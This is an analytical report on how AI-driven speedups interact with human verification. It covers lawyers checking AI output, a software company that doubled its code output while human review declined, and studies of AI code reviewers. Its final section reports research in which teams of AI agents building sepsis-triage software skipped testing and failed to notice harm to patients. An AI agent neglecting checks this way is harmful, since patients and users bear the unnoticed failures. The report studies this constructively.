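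Software can search more widely than people, but lawyers need to know what it missed. They can estimate recall by reading a random sample of the documents that the software set aside. Suppose the software searches a million documents and passes 100,000 to the lawyers, who find 40,000 relevant ones. The lawyers then read 2,000 of the other 900,000 and find 10 that are relevant:

- Estimated relevant documents missed: 10 ÷ 2,000 × 900,000 = 4,500
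- Estimated recall: 40,000 ÷ 44,500 = 90%

With only 10 relevant documents in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be from 83% to 95%. A larger sample would narrow this range but require more reading. The estimate also depends on the lawyers correctly recognising relevant documents.

The Los Angeles researchers could measure recall directly because they had three trained assistants review every case independently and took the majority view as correct. Each assistant spent an average of 14.1 minutes per case. A triple review would take about as long as ten ordinary reviews at the court's usual pace, so it is practical only for testing a system or auditing a sample.

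AI tools don't always read the whole file either. The Los Angeles assistant retrieved four or ten pages for each question, from files that averaged about 55 pages. The researchers rarely saw it miss a relevant page during development. But if it did miss one, the student could not tell from the quotations and would have to search the whole file. Omissions in an AI scribe's note are hard to spot for the same reason.

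### The verification-value paradox

If lawyers have to check everything an AI produces, they may save no time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, expresses this as a formula:

net value = efficiency gain − verification cost

In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj hypothesizes that any efficiency gain from using AI for research, drafting and document review brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. The reasons are that AI models can't distinguish true output from false, nobody can fully see how they reached an answer, and lawyers must vouch for the accuracy of their work. According to a passage quoted by Above the Law, the efficiency gain includes savings in time, salaries and other resources, and the verification cost is the cost of manually checking the output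 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) reports that verification is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, rejects the idea entirely. It argues that lawyers have always had to verify the work of junior colleagues and experts, and that many litigators relied on cases they had not read long before AI. Yuvaraj also gives no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than other cases. The critique adds that general chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, that people make mistakes too, and that the technology is improving quickly.

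A lawyer who replied to the critique considers the extra burden obvious, because it can take a long time to confirm that an invented case doesn't exist. But searching a good database for an exact citation is usually quick, and a failed search is reason enough to leave the case out.

The critique is right that only additional checking should count against AI. Suppose a careful lawyer takes four hours to write a memo without AI, including 75 minutes to read five cited decisions at 15 minutes each. AI cuts the four hours by 28%, or 67 minutes. The lawyer would have read the decisions anyway, so that reading doesn't count against the saving. AI loses its advantage only if it replaced the reading and the lawyer has to do it afterwards, which would take longer than the 67 minutes saved.

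The experiments contradict the claim that the savings are usually negligible, at least for the amount of checking the students chose to do. They finished most tasks sooner, even with that checking included in their recorded times. In Los Angeles they were also more accurate, a benefit that a formula about time and money omits. However, Yuvaraj believes lawyers must verify exhaustively, and the students did not. Some of those who used o1-preview handed in hallucinations, so they saved part of their time by skipping checks they should have made.

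How much lawyers need to check an AI tool's work depends on how often the tool is wrong, which they seldom know. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that without evidence of the error rate, lawyers have to verify everything or accept a significant risk. Under an American Bar Association ethics opinion, lawyers may verify less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. A firm could run such tests once for all its lawyers, but would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

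Better tools can also make verification faster. In an experiment that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two legally trained employees took 83 seconds to review an AI summary when the source text had highlighting, compared with 148 seconds when it did not. Software that checks citations is less dependable. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, a 2025 model, found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for recall and precision was only 55.0%, which implies that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer who had to investigate every warning would lose some of the time saved, and might start to ignore the warnings.

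### Rising standards

Chang expects lawyers to spend the time AI saves on more thorough work, because clients and courts come to expect careful work when technology makes it cheaper. Clients would then get better work instead of lower bills. This prediction is part of a broader argument based on the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Chang also expects cheaper legal services to attract new clients, and AI to create new tasks, such as checking its output.

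The evidence is historical. After Lexis introduced computerised legal research in 1973, lawyers researched more thoroughly instead of billing fewer hours, and expectations rose, according to a 1978 article that Chang cites. Word processors led to longer documents. Software for searching electronic files made it feasible to review larger collections, so lawyers had more to review, and a new specialty developed around the work.

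None of these examples includes a count of errors or of checks per case. More research is a plausible sign of thoroughness, but a longer brief may only take the judge longer to read. Lawfare also describes how litigants exploited the growing volume of electronic documents to burden their opponents more. Both sides can then do more work without being more careful.

Chang's sources on energy also suggest that people may not use up everything they save. In one review, consumers and businesses offset 20% to 40% of the savings from greater efficiency by using more energy, and price effects in oil markets offset another 20% to 30%. If legal work followed that pattern, 40 to 70 of every 100 hours saved would go into more work, and the rest could go into lower bills or shorter days.

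How lawyers are paid probably affects what they do with the time AI saves. Those who bill by the hour lose income if they finish early, so they have a reason to fill the time with more research or checking. Chang cites a 2025 Bloomberg Law analysis in which 39% of firms had expected AI to shift billing away from hourly fees, but only 9% had seen it happen. Legal aid organisations funded by the US Legal Services Corporation turn away 49% of the people who ask for help, so they are likely to use the time to take on more clients, many of whom would otherwise have no lawyer.

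Measurements from law firms could test these predictions, but client confidentiality prevents researchers from seeing most of their work. In a field study of legal aid that Chang cites, 90% of participants said AI made them more productive, but that is their own estimate and doesn't show whether they did more checking.

The Los Angeles court could use the freed time for either purpose. If AI cut the four minutes its attorneys spend on each case by 26%, as in the experiment, the court would save about 520 hours a year on 30,000 requests. Several judges there are already considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence, which would require more checking. But Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases. A 35% increase in cases would use up all the time saved, leaving none for extra checks.

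## A software company that set out to double its output

The Los Angeles court can still choose how to use the time AI saves, but one software company set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that output per developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level by April 2026. The share of changes that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, yet developers did not undo a larger share of changes. This is good evidence that the company avoided a wave of obvious failures, but many software faults take months or years to appear.

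### From pull request to revert

Programmers at a company work on a shared body of code. To change it, a developer edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, which proposes adding the edits to the shared version. On GitHub, a website where many companies keep their code, a pull request shows colleagues a description of the change, the differences between old and new code, the results of automated tests, and comments (GitHub, *About pull requests*).

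Suppose an online shop wants to accept discount codes. A developer writes the code, and an automated test confirms that a 10% discount takes £5 off a £50 order. A colleague then reads the change and asks what happens if a customer enters two codes. The developer adds code to handle that case, the colleague approves the change, and one of them merges it into the shared version of the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged changes go live automatically, so approving and merging a change is the sign-off for releasing it.

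If customers then can't pay, the developers can revert the change. This creates a new pull request that undoes the old one, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains. Reverting gets the shop working again quickly, and it leaves a record that researchers can count.

Reviewers can also approve a change without writing anything. Some do so after reading it carefully and finding no problems, and others after only a glance, following the rule "It looks fine".

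### The target and the tools

The company is mid-sized, sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. Its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how much each engineer could use them. He et al. therefore consider the company close to a best case rather than a typical one. The company gave them its data but took no part in the analysis.

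| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The pull request data begin |
| February 2025 | Usage records begin for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI |
| June 2025 | The company announces the target |
| July 2025 | Usage records begin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic releases three stronger models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |
| February 2026 | The company retires Cursor |
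| April 2026 | The data end |

Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as created by AI climbed from almost nothing to about 90%, and rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5.

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers grew too, so the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests.

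### How much of the rise came from AI

He and colleagues found no sign that developers were meeting the company's pull request target by splitting one change into two. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. However, AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and the researchers could not measure how useful the extra lines were.

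Longer hours explain little of the increase. Developers were active about 15 days a month, up from 14, while their output per active day rose from 1.4 pull requests to 2.5. They evidently used most of the time AI saved them to make more changes.

To separate AI's effect from everything else that happened at the company, the researchers used the fact that developers started using AI at different times. They compared each developer's output before and after that date, and used developers who were not using AI to estimate how output would have changed anyway. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. It covered the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom had no recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code. The main model is roughly:

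log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month's level + a × (uses AI) + b × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The month's level accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once, such as holidays or the target. The number *a* measures the jump when a developer starts using AI, and *b* measures how the gain grows with use. For the amount of AI that developers were using by April 2026, the model gives an increase by a factor of 1.46. That leaves a factor of about 1.43 (2.09 ÷ 1.46) for company-wide changes, which could include the target and any benefits of AI that also reached people who didn't use it.

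A simpler version replaces the monthly levels with a single before-and-after term for the target. In it, AI use multiplies output by about 1.8 and the period after the announcement multiplies it by about 0.95. He and colleagues conclude that the target worked mainly by getting people to use AI. But everyone received the target on the same day, so the data can't separate its direct effect from other changes at the time.

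The estimate of AI's effect is also uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and those who write more code automatically accumulate more AI-written lines. When the researchers compared users only with colleagues who had not started yet, the average gain was smaller, at about 18%, and could be due to chance. They argue that this comparison understates a gain that grows with use. AI's effect also looks too small because 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label.

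### Twice as much for each reviewer

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The changes were also larger, so based on the paper's averages, a reviewer who read everything would have had about 2.4 times as many changed lines to read.

They did not read everything. The next table applies the paper's figures for human review to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

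| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they did more checking in total. But each pull request was about half as likely to get a written comment, and the number without any human review grew ninefold.

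AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give. Automated reviewers may also have been catching problems first, leaving people less to comment on.

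Other figures on comments look better. Pull requests averaged more human comments after the company set its target than before, so discussion may have become concentrated on fewer changes. Pull requests with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across many software projects, human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes.

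### Waiting for a reviewer

Pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones without it. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to overloaded reviewers rather than worse code.

The company dealt with the queue by putting fewer changes through review with written human comments, which sped up work overall. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from the first edit to the end. This figure fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received written human comments, it had risen from about 63 hours to 114 and was still about 73 in 2026.

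All these figures are elapsed times, which include nights and other hours when nobody was looking at the change. The paper does not report how many minutes reviewers spent reading, or how many faults human and automated reviewers caught. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether an AI review is a good replacement for the human review the company dropped.

### What a steady revert rate shows

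The share of pull requests that developers later reverted stayed level or fell slightly. Pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverted than comparable ones without it, though the company may have used AI for safer changes. Merged changes go live automatically, so customers would soon have noticed if reviewers had started approving many changes that broke the product. He and colleagues call the result evidence against "an acute quality collapse", but not "a clean bill of health".

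If the revert rate stays the same, 3.1 times as many changes lead to 3.1 times as many reverts, and customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the rate. The researchers' model suggests that AI use raised pull requests per developer to 1.8 times the earlier number and reverts per developer to 1.4 times, so the number of reverts rose even though the rate fell.

Reverts are also an imprecise measure of faults. In *Why are Commits Being Reverted?* (2016), Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues compared projects at Sony Mobile with open-source ones and concluded that better communication within teams could have prevented many reverts. A team that coordinates better can therefore lower its revert rate without writing better code.

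Developers often correct a fault without reverting anything. Reverting a change can conflict with later edits to the same lines, so writing a fix may be easier. At the company, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, a larger increase than for new features (2.1 times) or pull requests overall. Fixes would then make up about 20% of a developer's pull requests, up from 14%.

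More fixes could mean that developers were introducing more faults, or that AI had made it worthwhile to fix old faults they had tolerated. The researchers sorted pull requests mainly by title, and AI may also title the same work differently.

To look for faults more directly, He and colleagues checked how often authors opened a bug fix in the same repository (a separately stored body of code) soon after merging a pull request. Within seven days, authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after pull requests with the AI label than after others. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were probably just busier. The results after 14 days were similar. This is mildly reassuring, but the test misses faults that somebody else fixed or that took longer than two weeks to appear.

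### Faults that take years to appear

Software faults often go unnoticed for much longer than two weeks. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 faults in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on phones and servers. Developers had linked each fix to the change that introduced the fault, so Qu could calculate how long each fault had gone unnoticed. The average was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years, or about eight months.

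In 2006, a developer fixed a problem that could make part of the system freeze, but the fix introduced a slow memory leak that lasted 19 years. The leak showed up only when somebody ran a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes. Nobody would have reverted the change in its first month, because it appeared to work.

Much of the company's AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended. If its faults took as long to find as those in Linux, more than half of the faults in code merged since November 2025 would still have been undiscovered in April 2026. A company whose customers use its product every day may find faults sooner. But Qu could count only faults that somebody had already found, so the true delays in Linux are probably longer.

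The delay before a revert also depends on the kind of change. In *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), another analysis of Linux, changes generated from standard fix patterns were typically reverted after 20 days, if at all, while changes that responded to warnings from fault-finding tools were typically reverted after 250 days. A count that stopped after a month would include most reverts of the fix-pattern changes but few reverts of changes made in response to warnings.

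Security holes can stay hidden even longer because a program with a hole may work normally until somebody attacks it. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues examined 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). Holes lasted an average of four years before developers found and fixed them, with about two years for the browser Chromium and seven for the encryption software OpenSSL, according to their university's announcement (TU Darmstadt, *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, 2022).

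*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that a vulnerability typically results from at least four separate changes. Each may look harmless in its own pull request, so a reviewer needs to know the surrounding code to see the danger. Developers with high workloads made most of these changes, but they also write more code in general.

The company may also be losing that knowledge of the surrounding code. Reviewers learn how a program works by reading their colleagues' changes. If AI writes a change and another AI reviews it, the author may be the only person who has looked at it, and perhaps not closely. Later, the program may fail with nobody knowing where to look, or a new feature may take weeks because nobody understands the old ones, and neither problem leads to a revert.

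AI already helped the company less with its older code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories from 2022 or later but by only 12% in older ones, and that 12% could be due to chance. In a few years, the code that AI is writing now will be old too, and fewer people will have read it.

### Too much review before, or too little now

The revert rate may have held steady because the company used to review more than it needed to. Before the target, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and some of those reviews probably did little but delay the work. Automated reviewers now look at most changes, much as the AI in MASAI took over most second readings while radiologists found more cancers. The revert rate stayed about the same for ten months despite far more changes, which supports this explanation, at least for faults that quickly cause visible trouble.

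The comparison with MASAI is weaker for faults that take longer to appear. In that trial, a second radiologist still read the riskiest examinations, and the researchers counted interval cancers afterwards. He and colleagues have no comparable evidence that the company's unreviewed changes were the safe ones. If the company had dropped only unnecessary reviews, the share of pull requests with written comments should have fallen less, unless automated reviewers were dealing with the problems first.

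The other explanation is that the loss has not shown up yet. Suppose that 2 in 100 changes fail visibly and another 5 contain a fault that takes over a year to find. If lighter review raises the rate of hidden faults to 7.5 in 100, the revert rate stays at 2%, but the number of hidden faults rises from 5 in 100 changes to about 23 in 310. The revert data fit this scenario as well as one in which the company lost nothing.

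The company could find out which explanation is right by linking each fix to the change that caused the fault, as Linux developers do. It could then compare the faults traced to changes from early 2025 and early 2026 at the same age, for instance two years after merging. For a faster answer, it could ask experienced developers to thoroughly review a random sample of the changes that no person has reviewed. If they found few serious faults, and no more than in a similar sample from before the target, the company could be more confident that the reviews it dropped were unnecessary.

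## Code review across many software projects

At the company with the doubling target, automated reviewers looked at most changes while people commented on a smaller share of them. Public projects on GitHub show a similar shift. Developers there use thousands of suggestions from AI reviewers, which adds a cross-check. But when an AI agent reviews a change first, the human review often shrinks to one short comment. The two largest studies did not count the faults that got through, so it is unclear whether the added AI review makes up for the reduced human review.

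### Faster decisions in 207 projects

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They split each project's history into three periods. In the first, no generative AI took part in reviews; the second began when a language model first commented on a change, and the third when an AI agent first did so. Agents can also look up other parts of the project and run tools before they comment.

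Reviews became faster in most projects once agents arrived. In the 46% of projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines. In the 32% that adopted agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. In both groups, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were faster than reviews by people alone. The remaining 22% had used language models on nearly every pull request before agents arrived, and their review times hardly changed.

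This measure divides waiting time by the size of the change, which makes large changes look faster. If a 100-line change and a 400-line change both wait two days, the first scores 20 days per thousand lines and the second scores 5. Changes that agents reviewed were more often large, so size may explain part of the gain. Size can't explain all of it, because these reviews were also less likely to take more than two days, whatever the size of the change.

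People did less of the inspection in the faster reviews. In 75% to 95% of them, the agents examined the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with a single short comment. After an agent summarised one bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the fix was then merged.

### Six warning signs instead of faults

Zhong and colleagues measured quality by looking for six "review smells", which are signs that a review may have gone badly.

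| Smell | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sleeping Review | The decision takes more than two days |
| Review Buddies | The same reviewer, human or AI, reviews at least half of an author's pull requests |
| Large Changeset | The change has more than 500 lines |
| Ping-Pong | Reviewers ask for changes more than three times |
| Missing Context | The description is empty or lacks background |
| Lack of Review | Nobody but the author takes part, neither a person nor an AI |

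After AI reviewers arrived, 78% to 94% of the pull requests they helped review had at least one review smell, compared with 69% to 76% of those that only people reviewed. Most of the difference came from the Review Buddies smell, which affected 16% of human-only reviews, 53% of reviews with agents and 60% of reviews with language models.

However, a project that uses an AI reviewer on every pull request automatically breaks the Review Buddies rule, even if a person still reads each change and the AI adds a second view. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that reviews got worse.

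The Lack of Review rule has the opposite flaw. It counts an AI as a reviewer, so a project where AI had replaced every human reviewer would show no lack of review. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that decisions became faster in many projects, without a consistent improvement on these six signs.

### As many accepted suggestions as people

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, the same team (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied what AI reviewers contribute. They collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 projects, up to November 2025. AI agents started 56% of these conversations and people started the rest.

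Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The agents made 88,011 suggestions and the people only 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. By that count, AI reviewers contributed about as much as human ones. But developers also left about 73,000 AI suggestions unadopted, compared with about 11,000 from people.

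Some of the unused suggestions were still helpful. The researchers read 383 that had received a reply and found that 28.7% were wrong, but in another 24.0% of cases the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. Most AI comments get no reply, however: 85% to 87% of the conversations that agents started ended after the first comment. If a developer neither replies to a suggestion nor uses it, nobody can tell whether they considered it.

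AI and human reviewers also comment on different things. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what a change was for or why the author had made it. These questions made up 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on AI-written code. A project that replaces its human reviewers with AI loses most of these questions.

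Suppliers have a reason to make AI reviewers comment less. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company aimed for "simple thoroughness" in its own AI reviewer in 2024. Its developers have since concluded that users value comments that help them move a pull request forward quickly. Commenting less could improve checking, because people who receive fewer useless comments may read the rest more carefully. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 3,109 pull requests that found substantial noise in AI feedback. GitHub tests its reviewer against known faults, so it could publish how many the reviewer misses.

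### Longer discussions, but about fewer changes

When people reviewed AI-written code, their conversations were 11.8% longer than when they reviewed human-written code, at about 1.97 comments compared with 1.76. These counts include the AI's replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request and then admitted that it could not create one, so the reviewer's extra effort did not go into finding faults.

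Other studies found that AI-written code gets less review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-written pull requests got no review.

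These findings are compatible, because an average over conversations leaves out every change that nobody discussed. Suppose people review 86 of 100 human-written changes and 50 of 100 agent-written ones, with one conversation per reviewed change:

- Human-written: 86 × 1.76 = 151 comments
- Agent-written: 50 × 1.97 = 99 comments

The conversations about agent-written code are longer, yet the code as a whole gets a third fewer comments.

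Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the share for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%. Projects had apparently begun to treat agents' work much like anyone else's.

Whether agent-written code gets less review than human-written code depends on the sample and the definitions. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports no explicit review for 58.2% of agent-written pull requests and 75.3% of human-written ones, the reverse of the usual finding. Researchers also have to decide whether a developer who prompts an agent and then reads its code counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. In the data of Agarwal and colleagues, that choice alone determines whether agent-written code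 gets more or less independent review than human-written code.

### A theory of when reviewers look closely

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain why review gets deeper in some teams and shallower in others. They used a language model to label 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then worked out by hand how the factors practitioners described affect each other. The resulting theory has 26 factors and 67 links between them.

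The same increase in AI-written code could lead to quick approvals in one team and long discussions in another. A reviewer with a longer queue gives less attention to each change, and AI-written code tends to look clean and professional, which can make reviewers less careful. But a reviewer who distrusts AI reads more closely, and one who can't ask the author about a design decision has to work out the reason for it.

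Teams can direct attention to risky changes by requiring human sign-off only for those, which lets the rest through quickly. Requiring it for every change makes the queue longer. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they were generally willing to review AI-written code if somebody had explained and tested it and would take responsibility for it afterwards. Rahman and colleagues also cite a count of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, of which 118 had a policy on AI contributions. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement.

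Like the ETTO principle, the theory has the weakness that it can explain both more review and less. It is also based on what people write online, which over-represents early adopters and companies with something to sell. Agarwal and colleagues present it as a proposal to test, and some of its links lead to clear predictions.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into line comments fell by 22%. The agents' code changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. If a heavier workload made reviewers less attentive, approvals should have risen most among those whose queues grew most.

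The reviewers may also have learned which code changes they could trust, as radiologists may do with AI drafts. The paper's conclusion attributes the shift to habituation, partly because reviews took 3.5 times as long while comments declined. But that time includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

### More code than releases

If reviewers can't keep up, extra code should accumulate before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of it does reach users. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately.

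Developers save their work in commits, which are small bundles of changes, and eventually publish a release, a packaged version for users. The study covers autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code under supervision; and autonomous agents, which complete whole tasks. Press reports quote different figures from it, depending on the tools and the measure:

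| Increase | Tools | What increased |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Autocomplete | Commits |
| 140% | Autocomplete and interactive agents | Commits |
| 180% | All three | Commits |
| 741% | Interactive agents | Lines of code |
| 65% | Interactive agents | Pull requests |
| 20% | Interactive agents | Releases |
| 50% | All three | Projects worked on |
| 30% | All three | Releases |

With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

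Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily that output can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is the limit unless human effort increases or AI takes over the human part.

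### Are the checks holding?

The gap between code and releases could mean that reviewers are rejecting bad code or that good code is waiting for review. Demirer and colleagues did not count rejected or waiting pull requests, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

The gap may also be smaller than it seems. A team that publishes a new version every month can include 50 changes instead of 20, so the number of releases stays the same even though no work is held up. The researchers could also measure growth in releases only for developers who had published at least one shortly before adopting AI. This excluded most of the sample, so the 180% and 30% figures describe partly different people.

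People may not want some of the extra software. From mid-2025, more new apps appeared in at least some of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Reviewers are unlikely to be the cause, since these apps had already been released.

The model also leaves out a third possibility, that people skip the check. In the model, unreviewed AI output is worthless unless AI has fully automated the stage. But projects merged a lot of unreviewed agent-written code in 2025, and the company with the doubling target also let more changes through without human review.

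More failures after release would suggest that checks are weakening. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals about how quickly and how often their changes reach users (throughput) and how often those changes fail or need unplanned fixes (instability). In its 2024 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. In its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, greater AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

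In DORA's 2025 result, more changes were getting through and delivery was less stable, which fits badly with the idea that the extra code is merely waiting for review. But DORA relies on people's reports about their own teams, and teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways. Larger changes could also cause more failures even if reviewers are as careful as before.

Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. People often credit this finding to DORA. If the 91% referred to working time per pull request, these teams would have spent nearly four times as many hours reviewing, so much of the increase was probably waiting time. Longer waits suggest that work is piling up, but reviewers could also be looking less closely once they get to it.

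### Teams of AI agents also check less

Software companies can avoid waiting for people by having AI agents check each other's work. But agents, like people, may leave a check to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) that ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

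Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 1 and 5 points with the two least capable.

The agents' records are better evidence of carelessness than a lower score, since software that treated everyone would catch every case. Although each team had nine agents, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, notice that it was harming patients or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours.

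The programmers mostly kept to the part the manager had assigned them. This is sensible for an agent that has learned to follow instructions, but it left nobody responsible for the whole. Hollnagel's rule "It will be checked later by someone else" fits the result, although he doubted that machines make such trade-offs unless their designers build them in.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers had separate reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager review the code. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and, in another version, told every programmer that they were personally responsible for that safety. None of these changes consistently closed the gap.

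Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed it to change any file. Teams with a lead scored 26 points higher on average, though the effect varied across models. When the manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone, the gain was 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable. The written requirements alone hardly affected how often agents tested the software, but they seem to have made agents more cautious in their own parts.

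The evidence from other tasks is weaker. When asked to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, teams scored 3 to 17 points lower than single agents, and this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. The same lapses in checking occurred, but they consistently explained part of the difference for only one of the five models. All five were Anthropic models, so teams built on other companies' models might behave differently.
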